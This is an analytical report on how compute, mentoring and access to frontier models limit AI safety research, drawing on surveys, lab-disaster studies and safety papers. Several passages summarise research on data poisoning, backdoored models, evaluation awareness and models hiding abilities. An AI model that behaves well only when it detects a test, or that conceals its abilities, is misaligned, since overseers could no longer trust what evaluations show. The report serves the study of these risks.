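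The gap between industry and academia is smaller in ordinary research. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware that was on average five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics, but some had much the same as a university group. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that academics lack both the money for chips and the engineers to run large clusters, and that some study questions that need less compute.

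The compute gap with the frontier has kept growing. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia. They also report that the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it grows nearly 150-fold in three years. A safety group whose compute doubled in that time would have kept pace with the growth in researchers but fallen behind the frontier by a factor of more than 70.

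This doesn't show that academics have less compute than they used to, because their share of large models would also have collapsed if their own compute had tripled while industry's grew a hundredfold. The limited evidence on absolute amounts suggests a slight increase. Besiroglu and colleagues counted terms such as "GPU" and "distributed computing" in the abstracts of machine-learning papers from 2012 to 2021. The terms became 33.0% more common in industry abstracts and 17.8% more common in academic ones. Such mentions are a poor measure of how much compute a group used, but a severe shortage should have made them less common. Compute also became much cheaper relative to wages over roughly the same period, so a group with a steady budget could buy more of it.

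Some research budgets have grown too. At American computing departments that award doctorates, median research spending rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before inflation. Allen and Taufer note that the increase in the final year came from the best-funded departments. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, but barely changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of this research, made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year from roughly the same total funding, and the proportion of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Average funding can therefore rise while more researchers go without, especially those starting new groups, as many safety researchers are.

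The best evidence on academics' compute is the 2024 survey already mentioned, in which a typical AI researcher could use about four GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics, so the figures are only indicative. They also found that four GPUs with more efficient settings could reproduce Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, in 18 days. The original training took 64 GPUs three days, so the total fell from 192 GPU-days to 72. A group with four GPUs can thus train a small language model from scratch, which is enough for some safety experiments, but doing so would occupy all its GPUs for more than two weeks.

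Although the compute gap between university safety researchers and industry is well established, a single survey cannot show whether the researchers' compute per head has fallen. It could have fallen even as budgets rose, if safety work drew in people faster than departments bought machines. But most authors of recent safety papers have no visible tie to the safety organisations, and many of them probably work in established machine-learning groups that already had GPUs. The case for an absolute fall is stronger for independent researchers and small non-profits, who relied more on dedicated facilities such as the Center's cluster and have fewer alternatives.

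### Safety staff inside the companies

In the 2025 headcount, Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. These figures are probably too low, but they suggest that the largest companies employ a minority of the field. Those companies also have far more hardware than any university. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's 2024 research compute at $5 billion, so a safety team that received 1% of it would have had $50 million worth. By comparison, Allen and Taufer put median total spending on computing research at leading American universities at $6.1 million in states that receive special federal help to compete for research funds, and $14.9 million in other states.

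Companies seldom publish how they divide their compute, so it is hard to establish whether safety teams get even 1%. The best-known promise came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

With that wording, OpenAI promised less than a fifth of its compute, because the amount was fixed based on what it had in mid-2023 and the company was expanding quickly. If its total compute doubled every year, an amount equal to 20% at the start would be 10% after one year and 1.25% after four. The promise can also be read as spreading that amount over the four years, which would make each year's share even smaller.

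The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI broke it up after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing several unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for GPUs. The anonymous accounts come from one side of a dispute, but they are consistent with the complaint from Leike, who was in a position to know.

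Safety researchers in that position are short of compute for a different reason than those on the Center's cluster. Their employer has the machines and is buying more, but other teams want them for training and products. Hiring more safety staff would divide the same allocation among more people, but management could multiply that allocation within weeks by changing its priorities.

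## Does a shortage of compute actually hold research back?

A fall in GPUs per researcher, as on the Center for AI Safety's cluster, may not have hurt the work much if something else was already limiting it. In 2022, a Georgetown University team asked American AI researchers what held them back, and they pointed to people and data more than to compute. Nobody seems to have asked safety researchers the same questions, and the closest substitute is a set of 23 interviews about hiring.

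### The Georgetown survey

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or who held technical jobs in AI companies. It received 410 complete responses, two-thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones. Asked to think of the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success. Only 52% gave large amounts of compute the same rating, and 51% gave it to unique data.

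Such ratings are weak evidence of scarcity, since an input can be essential and still plentiful. A better measure is what respondents would pay for first if their current project's budget doubled, because that depends on what a little more of each input would add. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

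Respondents also said that, over the previous two years, they had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. In that period, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Respondents revised projects about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers.

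In a survey by CSET, a Georgetown research centre, academics had spent less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours and were about equally worried about future access. CSET also reports that most academics did not consider compute a major reason to leave for industry. However, more academics than industry researchers said their needs had outgrown their access. Researchers who already used a lot of compute worried most, especially the heaviest users in universities.

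### Reasons to discount it

Answers to the budget question understate shortages on university clusters. Among academics, 82% used machines on their own institution's premises and 46% used nothing else. Where such machines are free to members, a grant-holder has little reason to spend money on compute, even if the queue is long. It makes sense for the grant-holder's group to hire a postdoc instead, but the postdoc joins the same queue and slows everyone else down, just as an extra boat in Gordon's fishery reduces the catch of the others.

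The finding about GPU-hours is also weaker than it looks, because respondents did not say which GPUs they meant. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used cheaper, slower chips. Hardware power varied fivefold among NeurIPS 2021 papers, so respondents who reported equal GPU-hours could easily have done very different amounts of computing.

Few people answered. The list of potential respondents had about 31,000 addresses, so if the invitation went to all of them, fewer than 2% replied. This could have biased the results in either direction. People short of compute had a reason to respond, but some of those with the least may have already left AI research.

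Others stayed in the field but changed what they worked on. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things" and said there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. Someone who picks topics this way rarely has to reject or revise a project for lack of compute, so the survey would count them as unconstrained. Any loss depends on the value of the questions they avoided, some of which might be important in safety research.

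The answers are also old, since the main survey went out in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. Much of the field has since moved to foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on these models rose from 2% of those accepted at eight major conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

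### Surveys about compute alone

Another survey seems to contradict the Georgetown results. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) asked 312 people in natural-language processing (NLP) whether a lack of computing resources had prevented them, in the past year, from running experiments important to one of their projects. More than half (57.4%) said yes, and 36.2% said no. About a third often or always lacked the compute to reproduce an earlier result. Reviewers had asked 30% for experiments they lacked the resources to run, and most of those researchers thought the request unjustified. A respondent to the Georgetown survey similarly complained that reviewers reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers had no compute for more.

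Lee and colleagues ran this survey in July 2021, so it is the older of the two despite its publication date, and it can't show that shortages grew worse after 2022. They recruited through a professional society's mailing list and Twitter, and warn that the sample does not represent the whole field.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a researcher can be unable to run an important experiment and still think that a good engineer would help more than extra GPUs. Lee and colleagues did not ask about shortages of people or data, so their respondents could not report them. The 57.4% figure is not far from the 76% in the Georgetown survey who had revised projects for lack of compute. Together, the surveys suggest that most AI researchers felt the lack of compute, but fewer considered it their main problem.

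Lee and colleagues also found that access to GPUs was extremely unequal. Of the 229 people who gave a number, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people had about 86% of all the GPUs reported. The difference between academia and industry was not statistically significant, because the few people with many GPUs were spread across both. Researchers at small companies had among the fewest GPUs but reported the least trouble running their experiments, presumably because they had chosen work that their machines could handle.

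More recent data show how much compute a published paper needs. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and used a language model to extract details from thousands of foundation-model papers. Accepted papers typically used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight. That range stayed steady from 2022 to 2024 even as the number of foundation-model papers grew rapidly. These figures are somewhat low. Where both the paper and its author gave a number, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments they left out, and 15% had used fewer.

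Four GPUs is also what the typical academic had available in the 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite. Researchers who have four GPUs will design projects for four GPUs, so the numbers would match whether academics had enough compute or had all given up on larger experiments. A sample of finished papers cannot separate these explanations because it leaves out the projects that nobody started.

Citation data are also inconclusive. Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between citations and the number of GPUs, and a stronger one between citations and the total speed of the hardware. They note that rich institutions also have better-known researchers and larger networks, which attract citations regardless of hardware. A later study of language-processing papers reached the conclusion in its title, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026).

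The only evidence specific to safety work is journalism. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), several people who test models for dangerous abilities describe their difficulties. Tests that can probe the newest models' security skills use so much compute that building them is becoming unaffordable. Some testers now get days with a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. Many also share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. Testers therefore crowd one another, but having more GPUs of their own would not relieve the cap or give them more time before release, because the developer sets both the cap and the release date.

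### Laboratories that lost people or equipment

Researchers may misjudge what limits them. A more direct method is to find events that suddenly took away one input for reasons unrelated to the research, and measure how output changed. Economists call these natural experiments. There seem to be none for compute in AI safety, but other sciences have two good ones.

The best-known comparison of how people and equipment affect research output is Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016). The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed university facilities. Because these losses varied widely between departments, Waldinger could estimate the effect of each. Losing 10% of its human capital lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the drop persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by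 0.05, and the department recovered.

Losing a given share of people therefore did four times as much damage as losing the same share of equipment. If we assume constant returns to scale, that ratio implies weights of about 0.2 on equipment and 0.8 on people in the production function. Ho and Whitfill's weight on compute was 0.67 for companies that build frontier models. If both estimates are roughly right, Waldinger's ratio is a poor guide to frontier AI research, which depends on equipment far more than science did in the 1930s and 1940s. It may be a better guide for a safety group that does most of its work on a few GPUs.

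Waldinger's result also concerns the loss of established scientists, some of them leaders in their fields, and adding a beginner to a department does not make up for such a loss.

*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines more recent disasters at individual laboratories. It covers about a hundred fires, floods, criminal acts and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America, leaving out any in which people were hurt. It matches each of 244 affected laboratory heads to a scientist elsewhere with a similar research focus, career stage and publication record. After the disaster, the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers than their matches, or 18% fewer when papers are weighted by their journal's impact. The gap was still there 15 years later.

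Several checks suggest that the lost equipment caused the decline. Scientists in the same departments whose own laboratories were undamaged showed no significant drop, and neither did those who lost less than $100,000 of equipment. Affected scientists published as many papers as before as first author, usually the person who did the work, but fewer as last author, usually the person whose laboratory hosted it. Distress or lost motivation should have reduced both.

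The effect depended strongly on the type of equipment. Baruffaldi and Gaessler call equipment generic if a laboratory can buy it, and specialised if the scientists made it themselves, as with purpose-built instruments or animal strains bred over many years. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 caused an estimated $4 million of damage, but one scientist there said the worst loss was genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

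| What the laboratory lost | Change in output, weighted by journal impact |
|---|---|
| Generic equipment only | −6% (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
| At least some specialised equipment | −24% |
| Specialised equipment, in a newer laboratory | −33% |
| Specialised equipment, in an older laboratory | −16% |
| Only off-the-shelf equipment, in the oldest third of laboratories | +63% |

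The first row measures a short interruption, because most of these laboratories soon replaced the generic equipment they had lost, often with insurance money. One team whose DNA-sequencing machines burned sent its samples to an outside company until new machines arrived, much as an AI group might rent cloud GPUs. GPUs are clearly generic too, but a researcher whose share of a cluster has been permanently halved gets no replacement, so the row doesn't show that a shortage of GPUs does little harm. The first two years after the disaster are closer to that researcher's situation, and in those years the laboratories that had lost only generic equipment did worse than those that had lost specialised equipment.

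The last row is evidence that generic equipment does matter. Scientists in old laboratories published more after losing generic equipment in an accident, apparently because the replacements were better. The outdated machines must have been holding them back, though the scientists had not replaced them before the accident. The estimate is imprecise because the group is small, and some of those scientists also moved into better buildings.

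Researchers who lost specialised equipment in older laboratories were more likely to turn to new topics, and they recovered part of their output. This fits the idea that a field can adapt to a shortage better than a single project can, though here the adjustment took years. The nearest AI equivalents are a group's software, datasets and specially trained models. The group can copy these, so a fire seldom destroys them and colleagues can share them without depriving each other. They still take years of skilled work to build, and more GPUs cannot quickly replace that work.

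There is less evidence on instruments that many groups share. A 2017 study by Helmers and Overman, cited by Baruffaldi and Gaessler, found that a large new research facility in the UK raised research output in the surrounding area. This suggests a lack of equipment had been limiting some researchers, although some of the extra work might otherwise have happened elsewhere.

### Mentors' time

A newcomer to research needs a mentor to help choose a question, spot misleading results and say when to stop. Mentoring is a rival input, because an hour that a senior researcher spends with one newcomer can't be spent with another. Safety research may run short of mentoring before it runs short of compute.

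The main evidence comes from interviews that MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, held with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a field with many talented junior people and too few senior ones to supervise them. They said that even with enough funding, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of supervision falls.

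Spreading mentors too thinly can be worse than spreading GPUs too thinly. Suppose a mentor has ten hours a week for supervision, and a newcomer's project fails with less than two. If the mentor takes on five newcomers, all of them will finish their projects. If the mentor takes on ten and gives each one hour, all ten projects fail. By contrast, an experiment that gets half as many GPUs may still finish, but take twice as long.

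Organisations therefore ration places. According to MATS Research, these organisations mostly hire experienced people who need little supervision, and they rely on recommendations from trusted colleagues because a bad hire would do too much damage. As with the Center for AI Safety's cluster, this mainly hurts the people they turn away, who may find nobody to train them.

Rapid growth makes this worse. The number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at most about half of the 2025 group could have had three years' experience in the field. If a field grows by 26% every year, at most 31% of its people can have five or more years' experience, or about one for every two less experienced colleagues. At 10% growth, the limit is 62%. The real ratio in safety is probably better, because some newcomers have long experience in other parts of machine learning, but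 they may still need help learning which safety questions are worth asking.

Money also takes longer to relieve this shortage. A funder can rent GPUs within days, but producing a researcher who can guide others takes years. But a well-supervised newcomer may later supervise several more, so the value of one more researcher includes the people they will eventually train. A funder who counts papers will miss this. That added value depends on whether the researcher becomes independent. The interviewees thought perhaps the hardest skill to develop was research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. They also said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show who has it.

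MATS Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it runs a mentoring programme and depends on donors. It describes its findings as impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative study. Because the interviews were about hiring, people had little reason to bring up GPUs, so the findings can't show that mentors are scarcer than compute. Some large organisations could have supervised more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount. Still, the findings agree with those of the Georgetown survey, which included direct questions about compute and did not come from an organisation that trains researchers.

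AI tools may increase the pressure on the few senior staff by giving them more work to check. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS Research that AI agents now write entire software features. Senior engineers get more out of these agents because they notice and correct badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it and leave others to rewrite it.

### Who is likely to run short of what

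Compute is most likely to limit researchers who run large experiments. Hao and colleagues found that studies involving pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a model, used significantly more GPUs than studies that adapted or ran existing models. In safety research, those running large experiments include people who train models from scratch to see how a harmful tendency develops, and testers who must run thousands of trials before a release date. They are probably a minority of the field, and the share that depends on the newest models seems smaller still. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* used a language model to classify safety papers and posts, and found that only 13 of 477 needed frontier models for their central result, though this count excludes work that people could not complete.

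For a university researcher whose projects use one to eight GPUs, compute mainly limits how fast the work gets done. Four GPUs are enough for a typical paper but not for two at once, and shared machines fill up before conference deadlines. More compute would help, but an engineer who could make the experiments run efficiently might help more.

Fellows on training programmes usually run short of supervision before compute, because the programme gives them some compute and their mentor has other duties. Independent researchers may lack both compute and supervision. Giving them GPUs without guidance is risky, since a beginner can use thousands of GPU-hours on an experiment that could not have answered its question.

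Whether compute holds back safety work inside companies varies by team. MATS Research reports that turning a safety method into part of a product takes senior software engineers, whom companies mostly recruit from their existing staff, so extra GPUs would do little for that work. OpenAI's Superalignment team had experienced leaders but seems to have been short of compute.

A shortage of ideas is the hardest to detect. Most of the organisations that MATS Research interviewed wanted people who could quickly run experiments on existing research programmes, which suggests that they had more ideas than people to test them. Most of the technical organisations expected this to change within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experiments and people who can open new lines of research become more valuable. If they are right, the field will run far more experiments per person, and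 many researchers who now have enough GPUs will need more.

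## Which safety research can be done on small or open models?

Researchers who can't get enough compute or access to frontier models can often switch to a smaller model or one with open weights. The easier the switch, the less a crowded cluster reduces their output. Switching works well for questions about language models in general but badly for questions about one company's newest model.

### What each kind of work uses

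| Kind of work | What it mainly uses | Which model it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and policy | Researchers' time | None |
| Tests through a public API | API calls | The model in question, often a closed one |
| Interpretability | GPU memory, often for hours or days | Usually one with open weights |
| Fine-tuning to show a chosen fault | A few GPU-hours per run on a small model | Usually one with open weights |
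| Reinforcement learning | Many GPU-hours, largely for generating text | Usually one with open weights |
| Training from scratch on varied data | From under 100 GPU-hours to tens of thousands per model | None, because researchers build their own |
| Tests of unreleased models | Testers' time and API calls before the release date | Only that model |

CSET examined more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights, and more than 130 that used closed models. Of the eight uses it identified, only prompting (sending a model inputs and reading its outputs) works without the weights. Fine-tuning and studying a model's internals mostly require them, because the few companies that offer either through an API restrict it heavily. The other five uses, such as compressing a model, are impossible without them. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt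 them.

Interpretability research can take little compute because it often involves only running a model and recording its internal activity. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for signs that models can tell a test from ordinary use. Examining 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters took about 30 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. They list 500 gigabytes of memory but not the number of GPUs. If they meant GPU memory, they used about four GPUs, for a total of about 120 GPU-hours.

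Researchers also fine-tune faults into models so that they know what a detection method should find or whether a repair has worked. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an experiment on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The experimenters suppressed the backdoor by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activity, then converted the vector to work on larger models. This experiment and a similar one by another group used less than $80 of GPU time.

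A longer series of fine-tuning runs costs more. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, since people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They chose models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, partly to keep each fine-tuning run under two hours. Nine AI agents proposed and ran experiments over five days. The total cost, including running the agents, was about $18,000 in compute and API calls.

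In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. This usually takes more computing than fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, because the model has to keep generating new attempts as it changes. If each attempt is a long software task, generating the attempts can take far more computing than updating the weights.

The compute needed to train a model from scratch rises steeply with its size. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest on 260 billion tokens. By that rule, the smallest would take under 100 A100 GPU-hours and the largest about 45,000, if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. The run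 for the largest model would use more than half of what the 319-GPU university cluster could supply in ten days.

### Open weights, small models and shared tools

Epoch AI tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests and sets GPT-5 at 150. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models since January had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, compared with its earlier estimate of three months and 7 points. The lag is longer for some skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Public tests may understate the lag, because developers can tune their models to do well on them.

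A four-month lag matters little for most research, because a study often takes longer than that to design, run and publish. Model size is a bigger obstacle. An open-weight Qwen model from July 2025 has 235 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 470 gigabytes, so the model needs at least six 80-gigabyte GPUs. A typical academic with four GPUs would have to store the parameters at lower precision, rent more machines or use a smaller model.

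As models get smaller, they lose some abilities much faster than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time, with smaller models trained on its outputs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3% and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9%. On the harder AIME competition, the scores were 79.8% and 28.9%. A researcher could probably use the small model to study how models solve routine problems, but not how they behave on problems at the limit of R1's ability.

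The supply of open models also depends on a few companies that could stop releasing them. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has recently shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and that Meta has wavered on open ones. If these companies stopped, their earlier releases would remain available, but open models would fall further behind closed ones.

Researchers can also share what they make with the models, such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. Training one can require running the model on a lot of text, but once someone publishes it, anyone can download it. Stored transcripts let people reanalyse a model's behaviour without paying for the same API calls again. Wen and colleagues released their datasets and a ready-made environment for experiments. Anthropic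 has published the software that runs its automated alignment experiments. It has also used Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in simulated conversations.

Many groups can use the same trained models, sparse autoencoders and transcripts without leaving less for others, so the compute used to make them, divided by the number of groups, falls as more groups use them. If 100 groups use a model that took 5,700 GPU-hours to train, that is 57 GPU-hours per group. But a sparse autoencoder works only for the model it was trained on, or a very similar one, so researchers may keep working on a model that has good tools long after better models are available. Researchers also can't use existing transcripts to answer a question that requires a new prompt.

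### Do findings on small models hold for larger ones?

Data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful documents into a model's training data, is a clear case of a finding that held across model sizes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* shows that 250 documents compromised models to a similar degree at every size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data.

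An experiment at one model size could not have found this, because it could not show whether the attack depends on the number of documents, 250, or on their percentage of the dataset. Applying the small model's percentage to the largest model would have overestimated the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of more than 20. Somebody therefore had to pay for the larger runs to learn how to interpret the results of the cheaper ones. Other researchers can now use that answer without repeating the work.

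Researchers disagree on how a model's awareness of being tested changes with its size. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while people are watching. Chaudhary and colleagues used a probe, a simple calculation that tries to separate test prompts from ordinary ones based on the model's internal activity, and found that the probe's signal grew predictably with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied a similar probe to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2, and found no such trend.

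| Model | Parameters | Probe score | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |

A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Depth runs from 0 at the model's first layer to 1 at its last. With 400 test items, chance alone could easily move a score by 0.02 or 0.03, so the difference between the two larger Qwen models means little. The fall in Gemma is too large to dismiss. The best layer also changed, so a detector built for the last layers of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could be using the wrong layers in the 32-billion one.

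Chaudhary and colleagues had left Qwen out of their main analysis because its results were anomalous and other researchers had reported that its training data contained test questions. Manek checked for simple memorisation of this test and found no sign of it. This weakens the case for excluding Qwen, and therefore the claim of a general law. Neither study included a closed frontier model, so they don't show how the trend continues at the frontier.

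A method can also stop working on a larger model. The best method in the weak-to-strong experiments recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods, which had recovered 78%, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The data and the training system also differed, so model size may not be the reason. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, and they had tried only one simple way of prompting it.

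Other methods have transferred between models closer in size. The converted steering vectors cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5% in models of up to 3 billion parameters, six times the size of the original. Anthropic reports that training methods for ten faults, including deception and flattery, still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them. Frontier models are probably hundreds of times larger than a 2-billion-parameter model, so these results are little evidence of whether a method developed on a model that small would work on a frontier model.

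Upadhyay and colleagues propose that governments require each frontier developer to release a small "analog" of its frontier model, with 0.5–5% of the parameters and the same training data. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000, including 5,700 GPU-hours of training. That seems far too low. At typical efficiency, 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs would cover fewer than 200 billion tokens, while frontier developers train on trillions. An analog would still be a better substitute for the frontier model than an unrelated open model, because it would share the frontier model's data and training methods.

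How much researchers can learn from a small model also depends on the result. If a small model learns to hide a backdoor, the experiment shows that hiding one is possible. If a small model never deceives its users over a long task, it may be too weak to carry out the task, and a stronger model might behave differently.

### How scarcity affects the choice of questions

Researchers with few GPUs have a reason to look for methods that need little compute, which other people can then try on many models. Manek's probe, for example, needs no training run because it is the difference between two sets of average activity. Epoch AI similarly argues that AI companies with little compute have an incentive to take risks on more efficient algorithms, and gives examples from DeepSeek. But it points out that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google,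 which have far more compute. Those innovations made models more capable, so they are only indirect evidence about safety methods.

The opposing worry is that researchers choose questions because a weak model can answer them. One academic safety researcher said they regularly drop ideas that seem to need too much compute, but that limited compute affects interpretability, red-teaming and benchmark design less. The earlier finding that very few safety papers and posts needed frontier models is consistent with both views, because it doesn't count the questions that researchers gave up on.

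There seems to be no count of model choices in safety papers alone, but researchers across science have shifted substantially from OpenAI's GPT models to open-weight ones. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for papers whose authors had used a language model. Among those that used a single family of models, the share using GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families reached 44.0% in that half-year, including 22.0% for Qwen and 8.6% for Meta's Llama, which was down from 12.0% in 2025.

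Cost may explain part of this, but geography does too. Dunivin estimates that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, and attributes 44% of the increase since 2023 to them. If safety research has shifted in the same way, more of its findings now depend on Qwen, the model family that did not fit Chaudhary and colleagues' trend.

Researchers may also be using weaker models than they need to. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best available at the time of testing, on the same Epoch AI index, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. That is more than the 8-point lag of the best open-weight models in 2026, so a lack of strong open models can't fully explain the gap. However, most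 papers did not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Reviewers could push more researchers towards open models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* recommends that researchers use open models wherever possible and that reviewers reject papers that don't justify and compensate for using a closed one. The recommendation is meant to make inferences sound rather than to reduce costs, since a provider can change a closed model without telling the people studying it. The paper makes an exception when the closed model is itself the object of study, as in much safety testing.

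## Why is access to frontier models scarce, and who gets it?

Access to frontier models is scarce partly because companies withhold it and partly because researchers compete for it. Companies keep the weights private no matter how few researchers want them. Outsiders therefore have to use the models on the companies' servers, which takes up server capacity and sometimes employees' time. More researchers can make both scarcer.

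### Which parts of access can become crowded

In June 2026, Anthropic launched one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anyone could use Fable 5 through the API. Subscription plans included it for only two weeks because Anthropic expected very high demand, but the company hoped to restore it once it had enough capacity. Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that defend software or run infrastructure. Since both products run the same model, a shortage of servers can't explain why so few people got Mythos 5.

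Safety researchers are such a small share of a large company's customers that doubling their number would hardly slow its servers. Price is the obstacle for most of them. The tool-use study mentioned earlier made about 200,000 API calls, which would cost about $7,000 with Fable 5, assuming 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call. Researchers reduce each other's access only where a company sets aside a fixed allowance for them, as happened with the testers who had to share one access point and its usage cap.

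Staff time is easier to exhaust. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists staff time and security as the two main obstacles to wider access. Someone at the company has to set up the accounts and safeguards, negotiate terms and supervise the visitors, and the few people who know how to do this are often busy. If each outside team takes a quarter of an employee's time, five employees can support 20 teams, and a 21st would leave less help for the others. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison, which would let the same staff support more teams.

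Secure rooms for reading confidential documents can fill up in the same way. The days before a release differ slightly, because ten teams can test the same model at once. But they all need the company's servers and staff in the same short period, so crowding is worst then, as it is on a shared cluster before a conference deadline. Testers compete for those days mainly with the company itself, which wants to start selling the model.

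### What each level of access allows

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what outsiders can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine the first two into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs, read outputs | Minimal, such as the standing instructions given to the model and a list of safeguards | Finding dangerous abilities and weak safeguards by trying many prompts |
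| AL2 | Grey-box: also see the probabilities of possible outputs and some internal activity, and fine-tune on one's own data | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | Measuring rare behaviour more accurately, and training the model to reveal abilities it normally hides |
| AL3 | White-box: see and change all internal activity, and fine-tune towards any goal | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Looking for hidden behaviour inside the model, and testing its safeguards separately |

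Even black-box access can give an evaluator more than an ordinary customer gets. It may include the model's written reasoning, copies saved at different points in training, or a version that the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Without such a version, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model cannot help with a cyberattack or has only been trained to refuse.

Grey-box access can make rare behaviours easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. With black-box access, an evaluator would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With grey-box access that includes token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the answer's overall probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. This works only for an answer the evaluator has already thought of, and a model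 can word the same dangerous advice in many ways. White-box methods can sometimes find harmful behaviour that no amount of prompting reveals.

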